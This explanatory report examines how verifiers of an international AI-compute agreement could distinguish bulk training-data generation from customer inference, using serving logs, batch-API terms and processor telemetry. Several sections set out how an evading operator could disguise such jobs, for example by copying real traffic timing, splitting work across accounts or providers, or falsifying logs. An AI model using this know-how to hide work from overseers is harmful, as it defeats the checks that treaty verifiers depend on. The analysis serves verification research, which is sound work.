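# Telling bulk data generation apart from customer serving in AI inference

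## Why permitted inference can produce training data

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training sets by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. Inference means running the trained model to get output, without changing the weights. Asking a chatbot a question is inference, and so is a company putting a million old support tickets through a model overnight.

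Proposals to control the most dangerous kinds of AI development mostly target training. Training creates a new model, and for a leading model it uses thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, which makes it hard to hide. Inference looks like ordinary use. The natural agreement therefore caps training and allows inference.

Inference produces text, and language models learn from text. The operator (whoever runs the data centre and has to keep the agreement) can have a permitted model write proofs, programs and essays for months, then use the results to train a later model. This data-generation job changes no weights, and the processors do much the same work they would do for paying customers. The verifier (whoever checks that the operator keeps the agreement) has to work out which of the two is going on.

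### Where one proposed agreement draws the line

A full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, contains this gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition banning any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", explicitly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts.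 Generating data does not optimise any parameters, so on a plain reading the FLOP used for it would not count towards any threshold.

Scher and colleagues want inference to continue. In their commentary, they say there are legitimate reasons to keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, and they treat continued use of AI chips as a reward for joining.

A rough estimate shows how much computing could go uncounted. Training on a token (a word or a piece of one) takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the network, and Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the operations of the forward pass. Generating a token takes only a forward pass. So if a model of the same size generates the text, and the later training run goes through it once, generating it takes about a third as many operations as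 the training. For a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, that is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about thirty times the level at which the draft begins to require approval for training. Using a larger model to generate the text, or discarding most of the output, raises the figure.

Scher and colleagues list "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models, and their proposed agreement requires anyone seeking approval for a monitored run to disclose all the training data. A reviewer would presumably notice a large amount of machine-written text. But that check works only on runs the operator declares. An operator can store the text and use it in a hidden run or after leaving the agreement.

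The most promising physical barrier, a limit on bandwidth between groups of chips, doesn't help either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link has enough bandwidth for text but far too little for gradients, the weight adjustments that chips exchange during training. This would hamper a large training run spread over many such groups, but not a data-generation job, whose only output is text.

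Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check what an existing one is doing. They were not very worried about this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to matter much. That reason weakens as the permitted models improve, since better models produce better training text.

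### The same computation for two purposes

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes inference-at-deployment, the computing used to answer outside users, from inference-during-training, where a developer uses computing to have a model do a task well and then trains on the result. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of its predecessor, o1. The method suits mathematics and programming best, because a developer can test proofs and programs automatically and keep only those that pass.

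Ord thinks using a model to generate training data once mainly lets developers resume making bigger models after running short of good text. Ord worries more about repeating the process, where a developer lets a model spend far more computing on each task, trains a new model to match the results without the extra computing, and starts again with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Each round of training used 25,000 games that the current model had played against itself with the help of a search over possible moves, and after 29 million games the program was far stronger than any human. Ord cautions that the loop might stall early for language models, and no developer had visibly made it work for them when Ord wrote in October 2025. If it did work, a company could greatly improve its best internal model without anyone outside knowing.

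Ord also notes that the EU's AI Act counts inference-during-training as training compute. So the same tokens would count towards the European threshold but, by the definition above, towards none of the thresholds in the draft treaty. Counting them is the better rule in principle, but it doesn't make them easier to find, because Ord's distinction depends on the text's purpose and a forward pass is the same however the text is used afterwards.

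Verification research has barely started on this problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI chips, from those a government could deploy now to the speculative. Most of them target training, and Ansari concluded that the literature did not yet have a comprehensive framework for governing the computing used for inference. Rahman and Tajdari found that classifiers already do well in tests at telling training from inference by a processor's physical traces, but a data-generation job is inference, so such a classifier would correctly pass it.

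### How a model answers a request

Any visible difference between bulk data generation and customer serving must come from how requests reach the processors and what work they require.

The serving software first splits a request's prompt into tokens, which the model then processes in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token in a working memory called the key-value cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading from that cache at each step. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) likens prefill to a single large matrix calculation, whereas decode repeatedly accesses memory. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode.

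Decode is wasteful if the processor handles one request at a time, because it has to read the entire model from memory to produce a single token. With batching, the processor reads the weights once and uses them to advance many requests by one token each. Early systems waited for every request in a batch to finish before admitting new ones, which left slots idle until the longest answer was done. Modern systems use continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves and a waiting one joins after any step. *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator of such systems, describes a further refinement in which the software cuts long prompts into chunks and adds a chunk to each decode step, so that one user's long document does not stall everyone else's answers.

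Batching also creates a tradeoff between throughput (tokens per second across all requests) and latency (how long each user waits). *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) models a step's duration as a function of the number of requests generating output and the number of prompt tokens added to the step, and assumes that increasing either never shortens the step. Suppose, for illustration, that a step takes 20 milliseconds to read the weights plus 0.1 milliseconds for each request in the batch.

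| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second, all requests | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 ms | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 30 ms | 3,300 | 33 |
| 400 | 60 ms | 6,700 | 17 |

Processing 400 requests at once instead of 100 doubles the processor's output but halves the speed each user experiences. A company serving customers in real time has to limit the number of requests to keep responses fast enough. Someone generating text to store on disk has no reason to stop adding requests until the processor or its memory is full.

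Users feel latency as the wait before the first token and the gaps between later tokens. The wait for the first token can grow quickly under load. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 processor, raising the concurrency, the number of requests in progress at once, from 1 to 32. The median wait for the first token rose from 42 to 759 milliseconds with the serving program vLLM and from 52 to 319 with Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM, so the increase depends a good deal on the software.

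A prefix cache lets the server keep the prefill results for an opening that many requests share and reuse them. In tests by Shewale and colleagues, a shared opening of 8,192 tokens let both programs skip prefill for about 92% of the prompt, and the median wait for the first token on vLLM fell from 345 milliseconds to 53. Chat services benefit because every conversation begins with the same long instructions. A data-generation job that sends the same instructions a million times benefits in the same way, so heavy reuse doesn't prove that a server is doing either one.

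### Sampling settings

At each decode step, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token, usually with some randomness. The sender of a request can adjust how the software picks.

Temperature controls how far the choice strays from the favourite. The software divides each score *z* by the temperature τ and turns the results into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

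If three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and drops to 51% at 2. By convention, a temperature of zero means always taking the top token.

With top-p sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and samples from that set. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two tokens and discards the third.

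The number of answers per prompt, often written *n*, sets how many times the model answers the same prompt. Maximum length limits the number of tokens in each answer.

These settings matter because someone building a training set tends to want variety, or many attempts at one problem, while a customer usually wants one good answer. Temperature and top-p are applied to scores the processor has already computed at each step, so changing them barely affects the amount of computation. A large *n* or a high length limit leads to more decoding for each prompt, which raises the output-to-input ratio (tokens written divided by tokens in the prompts sent). A high ratio can therefore be a sign of these settings even where nobody recorded them, though a long answer to a short question also raises it.

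### What each viewpoint shows

A verifier could look for a data-generation job in five places. The most informative is the request log, the serving software's record of each request. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a real log from a commercial platform with *A Year in LLM Serving*. Its key fields are the user, the model, the machine, the start and finish times, the wait for the first token, and the counts of input, output and cached tokens. Sampling settings are not among them. A log can also hold those settings, the prompts and the answers, but a verifier can't count on an operator having kept them.

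Physical readings give the least detail and are probably the hardest to fake. Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia's processors report once a second without slowing down. The counters cover how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host machine.

| Viewpoint | What it can show | What it cannot show |
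|---|---|---|
| Request logs | Sender, model, times, token counts, cache reuse; prompts, answers and sampling settings if the operator records them | What became of the answer; anything the operator left out or altered |
| Scheduler logs | Waiting time, priority, batch size, which requests shared a step and on which machine | Sampling settings, content, the reason a job had low priority |
| Network taps | Timing, volume and endpoints of traffic; content only where the verifier can decrypt it | Text that never passes the tap, such as output stored beside the processors |
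| Processor counters | How hard each processor and its memory work, second by second | Users, prompts, sampling settings, number of requests |
| Power meters | Total draw of a rack or building over time | Which model is running, for whom, or how many requests it is serving |

The request log and the processor counters need not agree. *Crossflow* (2026), a design for serving systems, relies partly on the observation that prefix caching can make the processor's work much smaller than the prompt would suggest. The log can record a very long prompt while the counters register hardly any prefill. This can mislead a verifier who has only the counters, but isn't a problem for one who has both records. Where the records should match, a mismatch is worth investigating. For example, the log may contain more tokens than the processors had time to generate, or a processor may be busy with no requests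 to account for the work.

### Who is checking

Much depends on whether the verifier or the suspect owns these instruments. Rahman and Tajdari describe two kinds of evader, each facing a different verifier.

The first is a cloud tenant, a customer renting processors. The tenant controls its own software, while the cloud provider controls the machines underneath and can read the counters, meters and network traffic without asking the tenant. A provider that hosts the model customers send prompts to also holds the request logs, including sampling settings. If it rents out bare processors, the tenant runs the serving software and keeps the logs. Ansari rates the use of billing and usage records as possible today, but notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers. A tenant can split a job among several providers so that no single one has records of all of it.

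The second is an operator who owns the hardware and is being checked by a foreign state or a treaty body. This operator controls all the software, can reschedule any job, and writes the logs that the verifier reads. Even the processor counters are of little use unless the hardware guarantees that nobody can switch them off or feed in false values, which Rahman and Tajdari have to assume. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whether a state could instead use security features inside the chips, taps on the traffic between them, or separate sensors for quantities such as power. They expect that all of these could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress.

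A state can also have the operator declare every job, rerun a sample of them on computers both sides trust, and add up the processor hours to see whether enough are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Scher and Thiergart propose this for finding hidden training, where a false declaration leaves hours unexplained or results that do not reproduce. A data-generation job declared as customer service is harder to catch this way, because the declared model did write the declared text in the declared hours, and the declaration is false only about who the text was for.

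How hard the operator works at the disguise depends partly on how much effort and lost output it requires. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring training, Shavit (2023) assumes a "covert adversary", one who will break the rule only if it can still appear to comply. Such an operator will remove any difference that is easy to remove. So for each kind of data-generation job, we need to ask how it differs from customer serving, who can see the difference, and what the operator would have to do or give up to remove it. That burden varies enormously. In the invented example above, an operator who cuts its batches from 400 requests to 100 to look like a chat service loses half its output, while changing the recorded temperature takes one edit to a log.

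## A year of customer traffic on one serving platform

An operator might try to disguise a data-generation job as customer traffic, so a verifier needs to know what real customer traffic looks like. Until recently, companies had released only logs covering an hour or two, samples, or logs without account identifiers. In August 2026, Nixon and colleagues released a log of every request that one platform handled over a year.

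The platform is Chutes, which sells access to openly available models such as DeepSeek and Kimi and also lets customers run their own models. The paper calls it "CompanyX", but two of the paper's authors work at Chutes and the published files carry the Chutes name. The log runs from 11 April 2025 to 12 April 2026 and covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 user accounts to 9,174 models, 5,252 of them private to the customers who deployed them.

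In that year customers sent 35.8 trillion tokens and the models generated 2.52 trillion. The average request had about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens, an output-to-input ratio of about 0.07.

Part of the imbalance comes from how chat works. The model keeps no memory between requests, so each new message carries the whole conversation so far. Someone who asks twenty 100-token questions and gets twenty 400-token answers sends 97,000 tokens in total and receives 8,000, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

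A job that writes essays from one-line instructions, by contrast, produces far more output than input. The output-to-input ratio could help flag such jobs, but a verifier would have to compare a suspicious account with others using the same model, because the ratio varies between models. Nixon and colleagues found the highest ratios on DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the lowest on MiniMax-M2.5, which customers use mostly for programming.

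### The regular patterns

Traffic on Chutes was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. Daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and then declined.

Arrivals were also bursty. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between requests, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Take two invented accounts that each send six requests in 50 seconds:

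| Account | Gaps between requests (seconds) | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8, 12, 10, 9, 11 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Bursty | 1, 1, 1, 1, 46 | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |

For the bursty account, four gaps are 9 seconds below the mean and one is 36 seconds above it. The squared deviations are 81 (four times) and 1,296, which average 324, so the standard deviation is 18 seconds. Requests that arrive independently at random have a CV of 1. Most Chutes models had a CV above 1, whether they were popular or obscure.

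Nixon and colleagues also compared each gap with the next one. For many of the bursty models, short gaps tended to follow short gaps and long gaps to follow long ones, so a model would stay busy or quiet for a while.

For the last two months, the log also records how many prompt tokens the server took from its prefix cache. For most requests, either almost none or almost all of the prompt came from the cache. Nixon and colleagues think this is because a request either starts a new conversation or continues one, in which case the server has already processed nearly all of the prompt.

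A zero in the cache column doesn't prove that the prompt was new. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) studied Microsoft's office assistants, where each model runs as several separate copies. The server reused 89% of the prompt on average when the next call in a session went to the same copy, but only 29% when it went to a different copy in the same region. The cache column therefore depends on the operator's routing, which can change, as well as on what customers send.

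Over the year, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to under a hundred, while prompt lengths stayed fairly stable, with a monthly median in the thousands of tokens.

That trend makes platform-wide totals a poor way to detect a hidden job. If such a job added 1% to the year's requests, each with 200 tokens in and 2,000 out, the platform's overall ratio of input to output tokens would fall only from 14.2:1 to 13.5:1. Ordinary customer traffic changed the ratio by more than that within the year.

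### Two other large traces

The closest comparison is *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 3.54 billion requests to twelve models on Alibaba's commercial model service over four months. It also found daily cycles, with peaks in the afternoon and troughs in the early morning, and a CV above 1 for the general-purpose models.

But at Alibaba, requests to a role-playing model stayed non-bursty for the whole day examined, and requests to two reasoning models had a CV near or below 1. Xiang and colleagues suggest that role-play requests usually come from a person typing into a chatbot, while general-purpose traffic probably includes programs that submit requests in bulk. If so, requests typed by many people arrive at times that look close to random, and the high CVs on Chutes are a sign that software sends much of the traffic there.

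Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, studied 1.48 billion requests to more than fifty models on a global marketplace. They saw no pronounced daily cycle in request volume, which they attributed to the marketplace having customers all over the world. Steady volume throughout the day is therefore odd only if the operator claims to serve one region.

Zhang and colleagues' burstiness figures aren't comparable with the others because they count the requests in each second and take the CV of the counts. On that measure, 1 is no longer the dividing line. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of *m* per second, the counts have a standard deviation of √*m* and so a CV of 1/√*m*, which is 0.1 for a model receiving 100 requests a second and 10 for a model receiving one every 100 seconds. They report low CVs for small models and high ones for very large models, and some of that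 difference may come from how many requests each group received.

The other measure, the share of an hour's requests that arrived in its busiest 5% of seconds, is easier to interpret. It was about 9.5% even in the steadiest group and sometimes reached 15 to 18% for small models.

| | Chutes | Alibaba | Global marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 6.12 billion | 3.54 billion | 1.48 billion |
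| Period | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Models | 9,174 | 12 | more than 50 |
| Daily cycle in volume | Yes | Yes | Not pronounced |
| CV of gaps between requests | Above 1 for most models | Above 1 for general models, about 1 or below for role-play and reasoning | Not comparable (uses counts per second) |
| Account behind each request | Yes | Yes | No |

An evader can copy all of these rhythms. The Chutes log contains billions of real timestamps, and anyone can download it and send requests at the same moments. Xiang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also released programs that generate artificial traffic with realistic arrival times and lengths. These programs are meant for testing serving software, but they would work equally well for disguising bulk data generation.

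A bulk generation job made to look like customer traffic by following the daily cycle slows down at night and at weekends, so it needs more processors to write the same amount of text by a given date.

### A few accounts set the pattern

In one of the Alibaba workloads, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. A client here may be a person or a whole application with many users. Xiang and colleagues followed the largest clients separately for 48 hours and found that their prompt lengths, answer lengths and burstiness mostly held steady, while the number of requests they sent rose and fell. Much of the apparent change in the workload came from one big client sending more requests. For example, the average prompt got shorter between midnight and morning because a client with short prompts was sending more of them.

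Concentration varied by model. For DeepSeek-R1 on the same service, the top 10 of 25,913 clients sent about half the requests. On Chutes, too, most models, including many of the heavily used ones, received most of their traffic from relatively few accounts.

Because 29 of the 2,412 clients send nine-tenths of the requests, a verifier with account-level logs has a manageable job: asking those 29 who they are and what they do. This concentration also makes a platform's average the wrong thing to compare a suspect with, because the average mixes a handful of very different clients and may not resemble any of them.

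Traffic from real heavy clients can look like bulk data generation. One of the largest clients of an Alibaba model that reads images sent only images of about 1,200 tokens, in similarly structured requests, for the whole 24 hours of measurement. A search for data-generation jobs based on uniform traffic would flag this client. It could have been labelling a shop's product photos or building a training set, and its timing and token counts would not show which.

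### Looking for the human customer

People take time to read an answer, think, and type a reply. In the DeepSeek-R1 conversations that Xiang and colleagues reconstructed, the time from one message to the next clustered around 100 seconds.

Nixon and colleagues measured the gap between successive requests from the same account to the same model. About half of the repeat requests arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, about 80% within 10 seconds, and 99% within 15 minutes.

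No person sends a follow-up in a tenth of a second, but an account whose requests arrive that fast may still be serving people, because one account can carry requests from thousands of them. According to Chutes' *Network Stats* page, the company's user count leaves out people who arrive through other companies' services, such as OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers' models. Suppose 25,000 people use such a reseller and each sends one message an hour. The reseller's account then sends about seven requests a second, and if they arrive at random, about half the gaps between them are shorter than 0.1 seconds.

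The other likely explanation is a program that sends many requests at once without waiting for answers. A program that waits for each answer before sending the next request doesn't fit, because even a short answer usually takes longer than a tenth of a second to write. But a script feeding a million prompts to a model also sends many requests at once, so a verifier can't tell from the 0.1-second figure alone whether the traffic comes from a reseller, a busy application or a data-generation job.

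Other signs of software are less ambiguous, but they give little evidence of what the traffic is for. Nixon and colleagues plotted thirty days of activity for a few heavy accounts and popular models. One heavy account called a small, stable set of models all month. It called some of them periodically, which they attribute to daily habits or scheduled jobs.

On one of the popular models, many accounts became active in the same part of the month and then sent requests at similar times. Nixon and colleagues suggest that these were related accounts or coordinated applications, perhaps spreading traffic to keep each account within the platform's limits. Splitting a bulk generation job across accounts is also the obvious way to hide it. If some customers already split their traffic to avoid usage limits, a verifier who finds linked accounts has reason to ask questions, but many of the explanations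 will probably be innocent.

Non-streaming calls also took a larger share of Chutes traffic later in the year. In a non-streaming call, the server sends the whole answer at the end, while in a streaming call it sends each piece of text as the model writes it, so a reader can start straight away. The change fits a shift from people to programs, since a program often has no use for a partial answer. It's weak evidence, though, and an operator can fake the pattern by changing one setting in each request.

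### Agents make customers look like machines

The spread of agents is the strongest reason to doubt the picture of a human customer. An agent is a program that lets a model work through a task by itself. When the model outputs a tool call, such as a file search, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done. One instruction from a person can lead to dozens of requests.

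*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 761 million model calls from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, in the first week of June 2026. The agent initiated 87% of them. Arya and colleagues found a similar pattern outside programming. The application issued 89% of calls in Microsoft's Deep Research tool and 60% in its Enterprise Chat, which they included as the less automated comparison.

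In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded their own and other developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The sample is small, at 43 people, but it covers two providers over several months. An average session had about 74 calls that followed a tool result and 9 that followed a user message.

| Workload | Calls sent by software | Tokens in, typical call | Tokens out, typical call | Prompt tokens reused |
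|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes, whole year | Not recorded | 5,850 (mean) | 410 (mean) | Mostly near none or near all |
| Microsoft Enterprise Chat | 60% | Not given | Not given | 27% |
| Microsoft Deep Research | 89% | Not given | Not given | 80% |
| GitHub Copilot | 87% | 68,000 | 247 | About 90% within a turn |
| Claude Code and Codex | 89% | About 120,000 (median) | 214 (median) | 96% |

The Copilot figures in the table give about 275 input tokens for each output token, close to the 294 to 1 from the totals in Zhu and colleagues' data. The Copilot totals give a ratio above 1,100, but they conflict with the averages per turn in the same study, so the lower figure is safer. These high ratios probably help to explain why answers on Chutes got shorter. Nixon and colleagues found that newer customers sent longer prompts, accounts came back sooner towards the end of the year, and MiniMax-M2.5,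 the programming model, had the shortest gaps between requests of the three models they examined closely.

Agents also send requests in quick succession. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* gives a median of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for running a tool between calls in two sets of coding-agent traces, and *Talaria* (2026) gives 0.39 seconds in a third set, recorded on a standard programming test. These times cover only the pause between an answer and the next request, and adding the time the model takes to answer brings the interval between requests to several seconds. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 8.3 seconds for automatic tool steps on a general-purpose agent platform run partly by Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Agents working step by step could account for many of the Chutes requests that returned within ten seconds,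 but they don't explain the half that returned within a tenth of a second.

*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) analyses programming-test runs, which had no customer. Their median tool pause was between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, the same range as in Zhu and colleagues' record of everyday work. But the test sessions grew to only 16,000 to 40,000 tokens, while the median call in everyday use carried 136,000. A verifier could use that difference to tell the two kinds of work apart, but only until the operator gives its agents longer tasks.

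Human pauses inside a session are a better clue. Copilot users typically left the agent idle for several minutes before their next instruction, and the share of prompt tokens taken from cache fell from about 90% within a turn to 55% at the start of the next. An operator can insert fake pauses, but the server must then either hold the session in memory during the pause or process much of the prompt again afterwards. However, many real customer tasks now run without waiting for a person. Zheng and colleagues found that 35.8% of tasks on the Ant Group platform began automatically. Most of the recurring ones belonged to groups that typically ran again within 30 minutes.

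Agents have not yet eliminated the daily cycle in traffic. Copilot traffic still peaked in the daytime at four to five times its baseline, because people start most of the work and because the sample came only from the United States. On the Ant Group platform, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, though the processors' power draw stayed at about 80%. Automatic tasks were spread much more evenly over the day than the ones people started. As their share grows, the daily cycle should flatten, and a job that runs all night will look less unusual.

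Agents may also change how operators run their servers. In *Human-Less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much output a server loses by keeping waits short, using a 32-billion-parameter model and prompts of about 64,000 tokens. Under moderate limits on waiting time, the server lost about 2% of its output with simulated human-paced traffic and 17% with agent traffic. Under the tightest limits, output with agent traffic fell from 5,130 tokens a second to 2,050. They created the agent traffic by removing the pauses from a public trace, so the agent losses are close to a worst case.

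Lian and colleagues argue that agent traffic behaves more like offline batch work than chat, even though it arrives through the same interface, and that providers should relax the limits for it. If a provider does this, it will run large batches for paying customers, just as someone generating training text would, and large batches would no longer distinguish bulk data generation from customer serving.

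### What the log leaves out

The Chutes log contains no prompts or answers and does not record what the requests were for. Nixon and colleagues had to infer which requests belonged to the same conversation from the token counts. Nobody has sorted the 6.12 billion requests into ordinary use and data generation, and some may well come from data-generation jobs.

Some customers on Chutes may have been generating training data. One of the reasoning models in the Alibaba study is "distilled", meaning that its developer trained it on text written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Chutes sold access to DeepSeek-R1 for much of the year. Any customer could have paid for a few million of its answers and trained a model on them, and in the log that customer would look like any other heavy account with long outputs. The private models are also ambiguous, since one with a single user and steady traffic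 could be a company's internal tool or a generator of training text.

This limits how a verifier can use the log. If someone labels every request "customer" and trains a classifier on the log, the classifier will learn to treat any data-generation jobs in it as normal. The log is good evidence of what passes through a commercial platform, but it doesn't reliably show what customer serving looks like on its own.

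Reading the prompts would be of limited help. Zhang and colleagues had software sort 100,000 requests by subject and found that nearly half were about science, but a student's chemistry question would get the same label as one from somebody building a training set. Providers often can't see a request's purpose either. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two Alibaba clusters dedicated to coding agents. Alibaba neither runs the agents nor sees their internal logic, and intermediary services may hide who sent a request.

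The log is useful only for judging a job by its size. Lian and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so training takes about six with the backward pass included. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP covers about 1.7 trillion tokens. That is two-thirds of all the tokens that models on Chutes generated in a year, so an operator could not pass off a job that large as an ordinary customer's. A more selective set of 17 billion tokens, 1% as large, would be about 0.7% of the platform's yearly output. For comparison, in the Alibaba workload where 29 clients sent 90% of the requests, those clients each sent about 3% of the requests on average.

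## Discounted batch jobs and how they are fitted around customer traffic

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon all sell batch inference to the public at half the usual price. The customer uploads a file of requests, the company runs them when it has spare capacity, and the customer collects the answers later. Someone generating training text rarely needs quick answers, so batch inference is a natural choice.

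### What the four companies sell

OpenAI's *Batch API* guide allows a customer to put up to 50,000 requests, or 200 MB of text, in one file and submit up to 2,000 files an hour. If OpenAI hasn't finished a batch within 24 hours, it cancels the remaining requests and charges only for those it completed. Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide allows 100,000 requests or 256 MB per batch with the same cut-off, though most batches finish within an hour. Anthropic's service opened with a limit of 10,000 requests, according to *Introducing the Message Batches API* (2024). Google's *Batch API* guide allows files of up to 2 GB and sets a target of 24 hours.

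Amazon sells batch inference through Bedrock, a service that runs models from several companies. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), previewed batch inference in November 2023 at the same price as ordinary requests, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports batch inference* (2023). Nine months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock offers select FMs for batch inference* (2024) announced half price for selected models and a typical wait of up to 24 hours. Amazon also sets a minimum job size, and one user's account, Classmethod's *Optimizing Summarization of 14,000 Articles with Amazon Bedrock Batch Inference*, gives the range as 1,000 to 50,000 requests.

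| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Half | Half | Half | Half, selected models |
| Time allowed | 24 hours | 24 hours, most within 1 | Target of 24 hours | Typically within 24 hours |
| Largest job or file | 50,000 requests or 200 MB | 100,000 requests or 256 MB | 2 GB | 50,000 requests, by one user's account |
| Uses the company names | Evaluations, classifying datasets, embedding documents | Evaluations, content moderation, data analysis, bulk content generation | Data pre-processing, evaluations | Evaluation, experimentation, offline processing |

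(Evaluations are tests of a model, and embedding turns a document into a list of numbers that search software can compare.)

Each company also gives batch jobs their own quotas. At OpenAI, a large batch job doesn't use up the customer's allowance for interactive requests. The batch quotas limit the number of prompt tokens a customer can have waiting, but not the number of tokens the model writes. When the service opened, the limit for GPT-4 Turbo was 250 million waiting prompt tokens, according to OpenAI's forum note *Batch API is now available*. A customer classifying documents of 5,000 tokens could queue 50,000 of them and, at 10 tokens a label, get back half a million tokens. A customer asking for 2,000-token essays with 100-token instructions could queue 2.5 million requests and get back 5 billion tokens. Both would fill the quota, but the second would receive 10,000 times as much text.

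The four companies describe the uses, limits and prices of their batch services without restricting training on the answers. A company's general terms of service could still restrict it, but the batch file would not show whether a customer complied. Anthropic's "bulk content generation" comes closest to describing a data-generation job, and its examples are product descriptions and article summaries.

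Batch jobs leave good records. Each line of the input file contains a prompt and can contain sampling settings, and the provider returns the answers in another file. OpenAI keeps the answers for 30 days unless the customer chooses a shorter period, which can be as little as an hour. Anthropic keeps results available for 29 days, and the zero-data-retention arrangement it offers some customers does not cover batches. A provider looking for data-generation jobs among its customers would therefore have the prompts and answers, at least for recent jobs.

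A tenant can avoid leaving this particular record by sending the same requests through the interactive service, at twice the price. In May 2026 Anthropic charged $7.50 per million output tokens for batch use of its mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The selective training set of 17 billion tokens estimated in the previous section would therefore cost about $127,500 as a batch job and $255,000 interactively. Short prompts would add little to either figure. The extra $127,500 might deter a student, but not a company or a state that wants to break an agreement.

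Amazon's batch service doesn't support tool calls or multi-turn conversations, according to AWS's *Process multiple prompts with batch inference*, so a customer who wanted records of agents at work would have to use the interactive service. Anthropic's batch service accepts both.

### Why half price pays

Providers can sell at half price because they buy enough processors for the busiest moments and have spare capacity the rest of the time. *ConServe* (Qiao, Anzai and colleagues, 2024) measured this spare capacity using a record of ChatGPT use on a university campus. One H100 processor running an 8-billion-parameter model could handle about 5,000 tokens a second, roughly the campus's peak load, before the slowest replies took too long. At the average load of 2,000 tokens a second, more than 70% of the processor's capacity was idle. Those figures put its maximum above 6,600 tokens a second,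 so about a quarter of its capacity would be unused even at the peak, because the server needs slack to keep replies fast.

Turning machines off between peaks doesn't work well. Load on the campus tripled within minutes, and *HyGen* (Sun, Wang and Lai, 2025) reports swings of the same size in Microsoft's Azure service. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that loading a different model onto a machine takes about ten minutes if a copy is nearby and two hours if it must come from another region. Providers therefore keep machines loaded and waiting. Once a provider has paid for a machine, a batch job on it is profitable at any price above the cost of the extra electricity.

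The companies' own descriptions fit this account. Anthropic warns that it may slow batches according to current demand, and Google says their speed depends on the load on its system. AWS tells customers with slow jobs, in *How do I optimize batch inference jobs in Amazon Bedrock?*, that running times depend on available capacity and the other jobs in the queue. None of these guides explains how the company schedules batch work, or whether batch jobs run on the same processors as requests from waiting customers.

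### How Microsoft divides its traffic

Jaiswal and colleagues give a more detailed view from inside a provider. They worked with a week of Microsoft's requests from November 2024, to four models in three US regions, and used it to test SageServe, their design for a scheduler. They divide the work into three classes:

- Interactive requests come from products such as chatbots and programming assistants. Microsoft aims to begin most answers within a second to a minute, depending on the product.
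- Non-interactive requests have deadlines of hours, for example 24 hours to summarise a store of documents. Jaiswal and colleagues also list data annotation and large-scale content generation.
- Opportunistic requests get a weaker guarantee, and Microsoft can evict them whenever more important work arrives.

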